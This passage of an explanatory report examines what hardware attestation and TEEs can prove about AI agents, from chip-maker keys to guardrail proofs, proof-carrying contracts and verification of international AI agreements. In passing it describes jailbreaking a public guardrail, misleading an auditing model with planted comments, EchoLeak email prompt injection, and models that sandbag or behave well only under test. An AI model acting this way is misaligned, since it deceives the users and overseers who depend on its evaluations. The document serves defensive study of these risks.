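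*Last barrier destroyed*, an article by Positive Technologies, gives an example of how much access a maker may have. It examines the management engine, a small separate processor in Intel's chips. Intel's startup code leaves the engine's fused secrets readable when a particular debugging module is running. The researchers call this a backdoor for Intel's engineers, though they had never seen the module. Their finding doesn't concern SGX or TDX keys, and access for debugging is not evidence of misuse.

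A government with power over a maker might order it to certify a false chip and keep the order secret. No such case is known, but A could not detect one if the maker did it competently. The danger is negligible in an ordinary sale, because no government cares about A's reserve price, but it is serious if states want to verify each other's AI systems. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so China would have good reason to doubt a quote from an American data centre. The United States would have the same doubts about a quote from a Chinese chip.

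A false certificate carries the chip maker's signature, so if one were discovered, the maker would have to admit either to fraud or to losing control of its keys. Every customer who pays for confidential computing would then have reason to leave. This risk should deter a maker from cheating for a client. It is a weaker deterrent against a single secret use of the keys under a government order, which the maker may have no legal way to refuse.

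Outside reviews also give some reassurance. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes a nine-month review by Google's engineers. They considered 81 possible lines of attack and confirmed 10 security issues, one of which could have compromised every VM on a machine. Intel fixed all 10 before the production release and published the source code of the reviewed components. However, the engineers had no TDX machine to test, and Intel did not show them the microcode or the source of the module that checks the memory configuration. They also did not review the SGX part that signs TDX quotes. A review like this is good evidence that Intel wrote its software carefully, but it provides no evidence about who can use Intel's keys.

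### Reducing the dependence

Public logs would make some kinds of cheating visible. Unmitigated Risk describes how Apple uses one for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run AI features for its devices. Apple publishes every production version of the server software in the log, and a user's device sends data only to servers whose measurement appears there. A chip maker could keep a similar log of its chip certificates. It would then have to publish a certificate for a nonexistent chip before anyone accepted it, but among millions of real entries, nobody could tell from the entry alone that the chip didn't exist.

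A verifier can detect a quote for a chip that does not exist by checking the identifier in the quote against a list of machines that a trusted organization has installed, like those described in the previous section. But this check cannot detect a maker that uses its stored copy of a listed chip's secret, because the identifier would be correct. Makers could remove this risk by having each chip generate its own secret and reveal only the public key.

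Open designs would let outsiders look for mistakes like the unprotected fuses on Milan, which Shen and Qin found only by reverse engineering. But publishing a design would not show that a finished chip matches it. Checking that means examining the chip under an electron microscope, which destroys it, so A could inspect a sample but not the chip B uses.

An independent verification service still leaves A relying on the chip maker. Unmitigated Risk recommends using one so that a cloud company does not check its own servers, and mentions Intel's Trust Authority as an example. When that service checks an Intel chip, A relies on Intel for both the certificate and the verdict. A service with no connection to Intel would still have to start from Intel's root certificate.

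Using chips from several makers offers the most protection against a false result. Two states could run the same check on an American and a Chinese machine and accept the answer only if the results match. Either government might be able to corrupt its own country's chip, but it would need the other's help to corrupt both. The makers would have to be independent, but Hygon, the Chinese maker, based its first server processors on a design licensed from AMD. A leak from either machine would still reveal the secret data, as it would with two cloud operators.

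## If the hardware holds, what does a quote reveal about an AI agent?

Suppose the chip is genuine and has no flaw B can use, nothing has changed since launch, and the quote comes from the machine A is talking to. A then knows that a program with a particular hash is running there, but not what the program does. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says attestation proves "code identity, not benignity". For example, if B offered two versions of the price comparison, one that erases the prices and one that keeps them, A could not tell from the hashes which was which.

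This is a small problem for the price comparison, because A can read the whole program. But suppose that later in the sale, B offers an AI agent that will read both sides' confidential documents and draft a contract. A wants to know whether the agent will keep A's documents secret and treat A fairly. To find out, A needs the source code behind the hash, the rest of the agent (its model, prompts, memory and tools), and some way to predict what these parts will do together.

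### From the hash to the source code

If the build is reproducible, A can connect a hash to readable code by doing its own build of the published source and comparing the measurements. Xie and colleagues did the work this requires for a small program that many agents depend on.

Agents often reach language models through a router, a service that forwards each request to one of several model companies. The router sees every prompt and password in the traffic and can alter the model's replies, for example by replacing the name of a software package with that of a malicious look-alike. Xie and colleagues moved the part of a router that handles prompts and replies into an enclave and kept it to 851 lines of code, leaving accounts and billing outside. The user, or the user's AI agent, audits the source, reproduces the build, records the resulting measurement, and sends nothing until a quote contains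 that measurement. The design blocked all four kinds of attack they tried and added about six milliseconds to each request.

Few users will read even 851 lines, so a pilot study tested whether AI coding agents could do the audit. One agent found eight of ten planted violations of the router's security rules, and another found all ten. The result is encouraging, but the pilot was small, and a developer hiding a back door would probably disguise it better. A complete agent's software is also far longer than 851 lines. Even after a perfect audit of the source, A still relies on the compiler, because a compiler with a back door would produce the same doctored program for A as for B.

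### From the source code to the whole agent

Much of an AI agent's behaviour comes from things other than its source code. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey, divides an agent into five layers, one each for taking in information, planning, remembering, using tools and coordinating with other agents. In the deployment it sketches, a TEE encloses the agent's core and local memory, while databases, storage and external tools are outside it or only partly covered. The table shows how much a quote can cover.

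| Part of the agent | What a quote can show about it |
|---|---|
| The agent's own software | Its hash, from the launch measurement |
| Model weights and adapters | Their hashes, if the measured software computes them when loading the files |
| System prompt | Its hash, on the same condition |
| Memory of earlier conversations | That nobody outside has altered it, though A would have to read it to know its effect |
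| Tools and databases on other machines | Only which ones the measured code may contact, unless they supply quotes of their own |
| A model that another company runs | Only where the measured code sends its requests, unless the company supplies a quote |

The last row applies to many agents in use. Jin and colleagues ran their agent's software in an enclave, but the software called its model, GPT-5.1, over the internet. Their quote showed where the requests went but not which model answered them. The router that Xie and colleagues built has the same limit. It delivers the model company's reply unaltered, but they assume the company is honest.

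*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes comparing the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with approved versions just before the model runs. This has only been simulated. In the simulation, one process makes all the comparisons and signs nothing, so it does not yet give a remote party any evidence.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that provides more of what A needs. Omega runs several agents in one AMD confidential VM connected to an NVIDIA GPU, and builds a combined identity in stages. It measures the system software and checks the GPU, then hashes the model, any adapters, the agent's code and its policy. For each request, it adds the input, the user's own policy and the result. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Omega can reuse most of these results,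 so a later request needs only about 0.2 seconds to attest its input and output.

A policy in Omega is a set of rules about which tools and other agents an agent may contact, and software outside the agent enforces it. A rule might allow only one purchase per task, so that a malicious web page cannot get the agent to buy two guitars when the user asked for one. Party A could ask for a rule that lets B's agent send data only to a short list of addresses, and the quote would show that the rule was in force.

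Omega treats every component as untrusted until it has measured it. Bodea and colleagues then assume that the component behaves according to its measurement. This is reasonable for a short program with a clear specification, but it is of little use for a language model, because nobody has a description of the model's behaviour to go with its hash. The performance tests of Omega also left out two of the design's main protections, measured boot and the hardware barriers between agents and system software inside the VM, so the complete system still needs testing.

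### Where a model came from

B might claim that it trained its agent only on public contracts. A hash of the weights cannot confirm this because it does not show how B produced them.

In *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), software in an Intel TDX VM with an NVIDIA H100 GPU carries out an operation, such as fine-tuning a model or answering a question, and hashes its inputs and outputs. The quote ties these hashes to the operation. B can chain quotes together, so that one shows that B fine-tuned a certain model on a certain dataset and the next shows that the resulting model gave a certain answer. B does not have to reveal the model or the dataset.

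Large datasets make this harder. They stay on a disk that the host controls, and training software usually reads the records in random order, so an ordinary running hash would come out differently each time. PAL\*M multiplies instead:

dataset hash = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × … × h(record n, n)

Here h turns a record and its position into a large number, and the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the result. If three records gave 2, 3 and 5 and the prime were 7, the product would be 30, which leaves 2 after division by 7. If the host altered the second record so that it gave 4, the product would be 40, which leaves 5. Including the position exposes a host that returns a different record from the one the software requested.

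The table shows how much time measurement added in a confidential VM, with the datasets on disk. Its percentages are higher than the paper's because the paper divides the extra time by the total that includes measurement.

| Operation | Without measuring | With measuring | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 258 minutes | 262 minutes | 1% |
| Training GPT-2 | 401 minutes | 425 minutes | 6% |
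| Testing Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 13% |
| A session of 50 questions to Llama 3.1 8B | 227 seconds | 256 seconds | 13% |
| Computing statistics about a dataset | 332 minutes | 577 minutes | 74% |
| One question to Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 198% |

Answering a single question is slow because the software has to hash the 15-gigabyte model first. A longer conversation spreads that time over many answers.

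Chantasantitam and colleagues leave side channels and physical attacks out of scope. They also assume that a trusted authority supplies reference values for the models and datasets, and this assumption matters more to A. A dataset full of contracts that favour B would produce just as valid a hash as a balanced one. If B keeps the dataset secret, A needs someone it trusts to have inspected it.

### When B keeps its code private

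B has good reasons to hide parts of its agent. The prompts and adapters may be trade secrets, and in a negotiation they may reveal the worst terms B would accept. With a complete copy, A could run the agent thousands of times to find the arguments that make it concede. But if B reveals only the hash, A learns only that some program ran unaltered.

B could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to convince A that B's hidden code has some property, without revealing the code. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why this is not enough. The proof is about a piece of code, and does not show that the agent dealing with A runs that code. The properties A cares about, such as the absence of back doors, are also too open-ended to express easily in the form the proof requires.

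Allen and colleagues describe another method, in which a language model inside a TEE reads the agent's private code. The model checks the code for known vulnerabilities, unsafe components and back doors, and gives it a score. A quote ties the score to the code's hash. When B later runs the agent, a second quote contains the same hash, so A knows that B is running the audited code, even though A has never seen it.

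But A has to trust the auditing model's judgement. Xie and colleagues' pilot suggests that a model can find most flaws in a short program, but nobody in the pilot was trying to deceive the model. If B knows which model will audit the code, B can run the same model privately and revise the code until the model passes it. B could also plant comments in the code to mislead the auditor.

Jin and colleagues use a different compromise, called Proof-of-Guardrail. The TEE measures only a public wrapper, and the developer loads the private agent into it afterwards. The wrapper contains the safety filter, or guardrail, and handles everything that enters or leaves the agent, including its tool calls. With each answer, the user can get a quote containing the wrapper's measurement and

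hash(question, answer)

which shows that the answer came through the published guardrail.

The simulated tampering described in the first section was always detected. Running in the enclave made the guardrail and the agent 25% to 38% slower, which hardly matters in a chat. The server cost 18.5 times as much, rising from about 1 cent an hour to 19 cents, mainly because the enclave has to hold all its software in memory.

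The guardrail itself was much less reliable than the proof that it ran. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It caught 54% of the unsafe content (its recall), and 59% of what it flagged really was unsafe (its precision). The usual combined score, F1, is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56

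where 1 would be perfect. A user who received a valid proof would know that a filter had checked the answer, but this filter missed almost half of the unsafe cases.

A dishonest developer can deliberately get harmful answers past the guardrail, which is known as jailbreaking. The guardrail has to be public for the proof to mean anything, so the developer can practise against it until an attack works. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting valid proofs. The private agent might also attack the wrapper from inside if it can run commands there, so they suggest letting developers load only prompts, not executable code.

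Two details of their setup weaken the evidence further. Llama Guard 3 ran outside the enclave, on a service that the wrapper contacted over the internet, so the quote covered the request to the guardrail model but not the model itself. In the version they built into a chat agent, the signed data left out the user's question, so a developer who controlled the chat could present the agent's genuine, attested "yes" to one question as its answer to another.

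For the contract-drafting agent, A could insist on a wrapper that blocks every message except the finished draft. This is easier to verify than a wrapper that judges safety, because it needs no language model and A can read the code that enforces the rule. The draft could still contain information from A's documents that A would rather keep private.

### From the agent to its conduct

Even if A could inspect every part of the agent, the agent's behavior would still depend on what it reads. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 attack in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. The email did not need to change Copilot's code, so a quote would have shown the same measurement before and after it arrived.

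Testing gives A some evidence of how B's model behaves. Normally, either B must give the tester its model, or the tester must show B the questions, which B could then train the model to answer. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) avoids both by running the test in a TEE, which keeps the model secret from the tester and the questions secret from B. The quote ties the score to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. When A uses the model later, another quote shows that the model's weights have the same hash as the tested weights.

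The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, in Amazon's enclaves without a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. Its developers expect that a version using protected GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times. They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions correctly on a standard knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a GPU, so a compressed model's score is only a rough guide to the full model's.

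An attested score is good evidence that B did not invent the result or swap the model afterwards. It is weaker evidence about how the agent will treat A. The test may leave out the situations that matter in this negotiation. Schnabl and colleagues also mention that some models deliberately underperform in evaluations. A model could also behave well only when it recognizes a test, and the quote would still record the good score.

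A can rely less on predictions if something checks the agent's actions as it works. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system that observes agents on supercomputers and attests whether the actions it sees fit the job each agent has permission to do. The system also looks for suspicious patterns across agents that share a cluster.

Proof-carrying contracts go further and check every action before it happens. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) illustrate the idea in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* with a family that hires a travel agency's agent. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, requires hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10, and allows the agent to send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock and can act on the outside world only through it. With each request, the agent has to supply a mathematical proof that

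for every state s′ that the action could lead to, C(s′) is true

where C stands for the conditions in the contract. Suppose the agent has already committed 900 euros. A booking that could cost up to 1,200 euros with fees might bring the total to 2,100, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock refuses. If the booking can cost at most 1,000 euros, the total cannot exceed 1,900, and the proof is simple arithmetic. Finding a proof can be hard, but that is the agent's job. The Airlock only has to check it.

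The Airlock can block an agent's action without information about the agent's reasons. In an illustrative session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating yet. The agent requests one, and a model that both sides chose beforehand gives the hotel a 5. Later the agent reads a fraudulent email and tries to send the passport to the address in it. The Airlock blocks this too, although it cannot detect fraud. When the trip is booked and the visa granted, the agent proves it and collects 300 euros that the family had deposited.

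Ciliberto and colleagues proved, with a computer-checked formalization, that the conditions hold whatever the agent does, even if it is malicious. The proof assumes that the tools behave as described. If a payment service charged more than its stated maximum, the spending limit could fail. The contract also has to state everything the parties want, since they could require a flight and a hotel but forget to require matching dates. The parties use remote attestation to check that the Airlock is running the agreed software, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the quote. Nobody has yet measured how long agents take to find the proofs or how much work it is to write the contracts.

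A could use such a contract to stop B's agent from signing anything above an agreed price or sending A's files to strangers. Secrets are harder to protect if the agent has to know them. In the travel example, the agent only specifies where to send the passport, and the Airlock hides its contents from the agent. But an agent that drafts a contract has to read A's documents, and could put what it learned into any message the rules let it write.

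The agent is also free to choose among the permitted actions. The travel agency's agent could pick a hotel rated 7 that pays a commission over one rated 9, and B's agent could favour B in every clause that the rules leave open. Whether an agent does this depends on its aims, and *AI Identity* (2026) concludes that attestation cannot verify that an agent's intent is legitimate. Even knowing the model's exact weights would not by itself show A what the model intends.

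## How much should one AI party rely on another's attestation?

A cannot rule out a stolen key, an undisclosed flaw in the chip or an interposer on the memory bus, however carefully it checks B's quote. Whether A should still send its price or sign the contract depends on how likely a cheat is to pass the same checks and how much A stands to lose.

### From a valid quote to a decision

Suppose a share d of counterparts like B would cheat, and a cheat can forge a valid quote with probability f. Honest counterparts always pass A's checks. A's confidence that a counterpart with a valid quote is honest is then

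confidence = (1 − d) / (1 − d + d × f)

If d = 0.2, then 80 of every 100 counterparts are honest and 20 would cheat. If f = 0.05, one of those 20 presents a valid quote, so 80 of the 81 counterparts with valid quotes are honest.

| Chance that a cheat can forge a quote (f) | Cheats who pass, out of 20 | A's confidence after a valid quote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.988 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 0.816 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.8 |

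In the last row, the quote doesn't change A's confidence, which was already 80%. Nobody has measured d or f, so the numbers are only illustrations.

Whether 0.816 is enough depends on the stakes. If A gains G by relying on an honest counterpart and loses L by relying on a cheat, it should go ahead only if

confidence ≥ L / (G + L)

With G = 1 and L = 9, A needs a confidence of 0.9. The quote is good enough at f = 0.05 but not at f = 0.9.

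A does not need a precise estimate of f. Combining the two formulas gives the highest value A can tolerate:

f ≤ (1 − d) × G / (d × L)

which is 0.44 in this example. A can therefore rely on the quote whether it puts f at 0.05 or at 0.3. If a betrayal would cost 99 instead of 9, the limit drops to 0.04, and A would need to be very sure of the hardware. If it would cost only 2, A could go ahead without any quote.

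Asking B for ten quotes instead of one barely helps, because a cheat who can forge one can usually forge ten. If A becomes known for accepting any valid quote, cheats with a stolen key will seek it out, which will raise d, the share of cheats among A's counterparts.

### Programs that read each other's code

The formulas treat B's honesty as given, but B may decide whether to cheat after working out what it would gain. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, a theory of games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before acting. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only its own program.

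The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses the traditional payoffs. Two players who cooperate get R = 3 each, and two who defect get P = 1 each. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T = 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In the ordinary game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

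If both players submit a program that cooperates with an identical program and defects against any other, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

In practice, each program has to rely on a quote for the other's code. Suppose B presents a forged quote for the cooperative program while running one that always defects. With probability f the forgery succeeds and B gets T. Otherwise A's program detects it and defects, and B gets P. If forging costs c, honesty is stable as long as

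f × T + (1 − f) × P − c ≤ R

With the payoffs above, this condition becomes c ≥ 4f − 2. If forgery works at most half the time, B gains nothing by trying it, even if it is free (c = 0). If it works 90% of the time, c must be at least 1.6 to deter B.

A stolen key changes this calculation because B can reuse it. If B uses the key in n deals, the cost per deal is c/n. Suppose, again as an illustration, that stealing the key costs 100, far more than B could gain from any one deal. With f = 0.9, honesty remains stable for up to 62 deals, since 100/62 is just above 1.6. From 63 deals on, stealing the key is profitable. An operator with a thousand AI agents could reach that number in an afternoon, unless the maker found out and revoked the key first.

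A's agent also has to understand the program it reads. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% when they scrambled every name. Models have improved since 2025, but these strategies are short. If A's agent misreads a program, B can exploit the mistake even if the quote is genuine.

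### How valuable a secret can TEEs protect?

A sale is harder to negotiate when the secret is itself for sale than when each side is only hiding a reserve price. An inventor has to describe an invention before an investor will pay for it, but an investor who has heard the description no longer needs to pay. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents for both sides bargain inside a TEE. The program there releases the invention and the payment together if the agents agree, and deletes everything if they don't.

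Since a TEE can fail, the secret is split among several TEE providers so that any k of them can reconstruct it, while fewer than k learn nothing. The question is then whether k providers would gain by colluding. Suppose the secret is worth V, each provider's breach is detected independently with probability p, and a provider pays a penalty C if the collusion is discovered.

The chance that nobody detects any of the k breaches is (1 − p)^k. In that case each conspirator gets V/k. Otherwise each pays C. Collusion does not pay if

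(1 − p)^k × V/k ≤ (1 − (1 − p)^k) × C

so the most valuable secret that the arrangement can protect is

V = k × (1 − (1 − p)^k) × C / (1 − p)^k

Stephenson and colleagues reach the same result, but an intermediate line of their derivation uses p^k, the chance of detecting all k breaches, where it should use the chance of detecting at least one.

With p = 0.1 and C = $10 million, a single provider can safely hold a secret worth up to $1.1 million. If it takes three providers to reconstruct the secret, the limit rises to $11.2 million, because the conspirators would have to share the proceeds and would face a 27% chance of getting caught instead of 10%. An inventor whose secret is worth more can still disclose part of it, up to the limit.

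The limit depends heavily on p, the probability of detection. If p is 0.001 instead of 0.1, the limit for three providers falls from $11.2 million to about $90,000. Stephenson and colleagues expect a breach to leave traces, for example in a platform's logs, but a program under attack by Membuster or DDRop cannot detect the attack.

The breaches may not be independent either. Three cloud companies that all use Intel servers share Intel's flaws. If one attacker can breach all three TEEs with the same method and risks detection only once, splitting the secret adds no protection and the limit returns to $1.1 million. A government that could give orders to all three companies would have the same advantage, and it might also compensate them for the penalty.

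Stephenson and colleagues estimate that five cloud companies could protect a secret worth about $1 billion if any three of them could reconstruct it. They put the chance of detecting a single breach at only 0.005 but assume that a conspiracy of three is as likely to be detected as nine separate breaches. If the three breaches are instead detected independently, the same figures give $341 million. They set the penalty at $7.5 billion by assuming that a company caught once would lose its entire confidential computing business. The real penalty may be smaller, since customers kept using SGX after several thefts of attestation keys, though researchers committed those thefts, not a provider.

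The model describes dishonest providers. If B runs the TEE on its own server, B needs no accomplices and keeps everything it steals, so k is 1 and C is what B would lose if A could prove the theft.

AI agents that bargain in this way also have to judge the evidence, and they do it badly. In *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026), ten language models played the inventor's agent and answered an investor's questions about ten inventions. Another model scored how much they revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The attestation was simulated, so the agent saw only whether the check had passed.

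| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in a TEE | 0.303 |
| It is in a TEE, with no evidence | 0.445 |
| It is in a TEE, and attestation succeeded | 0.468 |
| It is in a TEE, but attestation failed | 0.091 |

All ten models became more guarded after a failed check. On average, though, they disclosed only slightly more after a successful check than after the bare claim, which B could make whether or not it was true. The effect varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed more than twice as much after a successful check, while GPT-4o disclosed 71% less. It would be safer for A to leave the decision to ordinary code that verifies the quote and applies a threshold like L/(G + L), and to give its agent only the information that the code has cleared for release.

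### What both sides can believe at once

Some agreements need confidence on both sides. Suppose two AI developers would each pause a risky training run, but only if the other does too. Each has to trust the other, expect the other to trust it, expect the other to expect this, and so on. If this endless chain holds with certainty, the parties have common knowledge.

In 1989 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet defined common p-belief, a weaker condition than common knowledge. It holds when everyone believes something with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone believes it that strongly, and so on. They showed that if p is close to 1, players can sustain nearly the same behaviour as under common knowledge.

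The endless chain is easier to establish than it looks. It is enough to find an event that, whenever it happens, makes each party at least p confident that it has happened. For the two developers, the event could be that both are running an agreed monitoring program and both have received the other's quote. With d = 0.2 and f = 0.05, a developer with a valid quote from the other side is 0.988 confident in it. The one who sent the last message can't be sure that it arrived. If 1% of messages get lost, that developer's confidence is

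0.988 × 0.99 = 0.978

The event is therefore common 0.978-belief. If each developer needs 0.9 confidence to pause, both can pause. With f = 0.9, the figure would be about 0.81, so two honest developers would both keep training.

The calculation assumes that the developers agree about d and f and know that they agree. If one suspects the other of hiding a flaw in the chip, it will use a higher f. The other may then decline to pause as well, because it no longer expects its partner to pause. Published attack research helps because it lets both developers base their estimates on the same facts.

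Two parties cannot reach common knowledge by exchanging attestation quotes, because each would have to rule out forgery entirely. Exchanging more quotes does not help, since a cheat can forge later quotes the same way as earlier ones, and whoever sends the last message never learns whether it arrived.

### Three settings

The values of d and f depend heavily on who owns the hardware and what is at stake. The table applies the confidence formula to three settings. The inputs are rough judgements based on the attacks described earlier, not measurements.

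| Setting | d | f | Confidence | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business deal, server at a neutral cloud company | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.988 | 0.9 |
| Business deal, server in B's own building | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.816 | 0.9 |
| Agreement between rival states, server in the other state's data centre | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.99 |

If a neutral cloud company hosts the machine, B has to find an accomplice there or an unpatched flaw that it can exploit from outside. If A has confirmed where the machine is and tied the quote to its connection, an f of 0.05 seems reasonable for an ordinary company. Even if f were 0.2, A's confidence would be 0.952.

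If B has a strong motive and runs an Intel server in its own building, 0.9 is a reasonable estimate for f. A can still accept the quote for a small sale, but for a large deal it needs some other reason to trust B. If B is an established company that would face lawsuits and lose customers, d might be only 0.05. A's confidence would then be 0.955 with the quote and 0.95 without it, so nearly all of it would come from what B stands to lose.

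Rival AI developers in one country can often get closer to the neutral-cloud arrangement, because they can agree on an outside host for a small joint computation and can sue each other. But they cannot easily move a frontier training run to such a host. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that, until cluster-wide protection is ready for production, TEEs are better suited to limited checks on a single GPU than to attesting a whole frontier training run. An attested safety test of a finished model, like the one Schnabl and colleagues built, is therefore more realistic than a continuous record of how a developer trained the model.

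Attestation is hardest to rely on between states, because each might regard a successful deception as a strategic victory and no court can fully compensate the loser. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers the security features of current and upcoming AI chips unlikely to withstand a state's attacks, for several reasons. Chip companies put performance ahead of security and seldom invite leading outside experts to attack their products. A state may distrust the other side's suppliers. A flaw in finished hardware usually can't be repaired, and replacing four million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

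Baker and colleagues treat the chip's own evidence as one of six layers. The others are taps on the network cables, sensors such as power meters, programmes for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself, but they think states could probably get around the technical layers until research advances considerably.

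Other proposals also avoid relying on the chip alone. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements. The four that include checks built into the chip also include external monitoring devices and on-site inspectors. Seven of the eight include inspectors.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that states can often make up for missing technical tools by giving each other more access, such as physical inspections of data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, some of them with existing hardware.

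But more access has drawbacks. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), states that do not trust the monitoring of chips might have to show each other every workload, or switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm it. Switching the chips off would also end their ordinary, profitable use. Better verification tools would mainly make an agreement less burdensome to keep.

Governments have only begun to discuss this. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, describes verification mechanisms at varying stages of maturity and calls for more research and testing. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed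 to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Even on perfect hardware, attestation would be of limited help with that promise, because a quote could show that a program waits for an approval but not that a person thought about the decision before giving it.

### Evidence that does not depend on the chip

Other evidence is especially valuable if it fails for different reasons than the quote. Suppose an independent check catches 70% of cheats, so that 30% get past it. A cheat on B's own server then has to beat both, with a probability of

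0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

and A's confidence rises from 0.816 to 0.937, which is enough for the business deal. The check on its own would have given 0.930, so it does most of the work. The calculation also assumes that the check never rejects an honest counterpart.

One such check is to rerun part of the work on another computer and compare the results. The hard part is making the other side reveal everything it ran. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device hashes all the data going in and out and sends only the hashes to the inspecting state. Inspectors later pick some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the data behind them to a separate facility, which repeats the computations and checks that the outputs match.

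The two states never have to trust the same processor. Passive optical splitters give each side its own copy of the signals, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors. The device also rewrites packet headers and evens out timing to keep the operator from hiding messages in them.

If the operator misreports a share x of its records, m random checks will expose it with probability

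1 − (1 − x)^m

With 3,200 checks, the inspectors have a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports one record in 1,000, however much data the centre handles. If the operator misreports only one record in a million, the chance falls to 0.3%. Sampling therefore suits an agreement about large amounts of computing, but does little to stop a single leak.

Nobody has built the device yet. Guards would also have to make sure that the data centre has no other connections. A secret computation would escape notice as long as its results stayed inside. Repeating an AI computation does not always give exactly the same result, which leaves the operator some room to hide information. The facility that repeats the computations also needs trustworthy computers. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting state supply and guard these computers while the other state controls what leaves the building,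 so that each relies on its own people for what it cares about most.

**Tests for model substitution.** A customer who rents a language model over the internet can usually examine only its answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined whether those answers can reveal that a provider is charging for one model and serving a cheaper one. Earlier classifiers had told different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models of the same family about 80% of the time. When Cai and colleagues used classifiers to distinguish a model from a compressed version of itself, the results were no better than chance.

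A dishonest provider can also evade detection by instructing the substitute model to give a false name, or by recognizing well-known test questions and sending only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues also tried a statistical test that compares the provider's answers with those from a genuine copy of the model. It could detect a compressed version of a large model, but did no better than chance when the provider substituted only 20% of the answers.

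The most sensitive software method compares the probabilities the model assigns to each word. But it needs a reference copy of the model, differences in hardware and software make the result less precise, and the provider can withhold the probabilities. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a newer, low-cost test, evaluated on 16 models, that also estimates what share of requests a provider diverts to another model.

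Cai and colleagues conclude that TEEs offer the strongest protection against model substitution, and measured a throughput loss of less than 3% on a busy server. That protection holds if the provider cannot forge quotes. Behavioural tests miss subtle changes, but they would reveal a crude swap even if every quote were false, as when TEE.fail passed off an unprotected chat interface as attested. Customers should use both attestation and behavioural tests where they can.

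**Cryptographic proofs.** With a zero-knowledge proof, B could show that an answer came from a particular model and input without revealing either. The proof rests on mathematics, so it doesn't matter who owns the server. Cai and colleagues note that such proofs still take far too much computation to use routinely with large language models. Stephenson and colleagues add that the buyer of a secret has to know which properties to ask about, and that a seller who proves something is possible may already have given away the most valuable part.

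Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. Thijsman and colleagues describe it and methods for computing on encrypted data as several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computing, and therefore impractical for general workloads. Both are far too slow to run an AI agent that drafts contracts.

Secure two-party computation is fast enough for comparing two reserve prices. An ordinary computer makes the comparison in well under a microsecond, so even a millionfold slowdown would leave it under a second. Andrew Yao posed almost exactly this problem in 1982, with two millionaires who want to know which is richer without disclosing their wealth. A and B can each run such a protocol on their own machine and learn only whether a deal is possible. B could still enter a false price to probe A's limit, as it could with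 a TEE, so A should agree to only one run. But a stolen attestation key or an interposer wouldn't help B, because A's price would never be on B's server in a form B could read.
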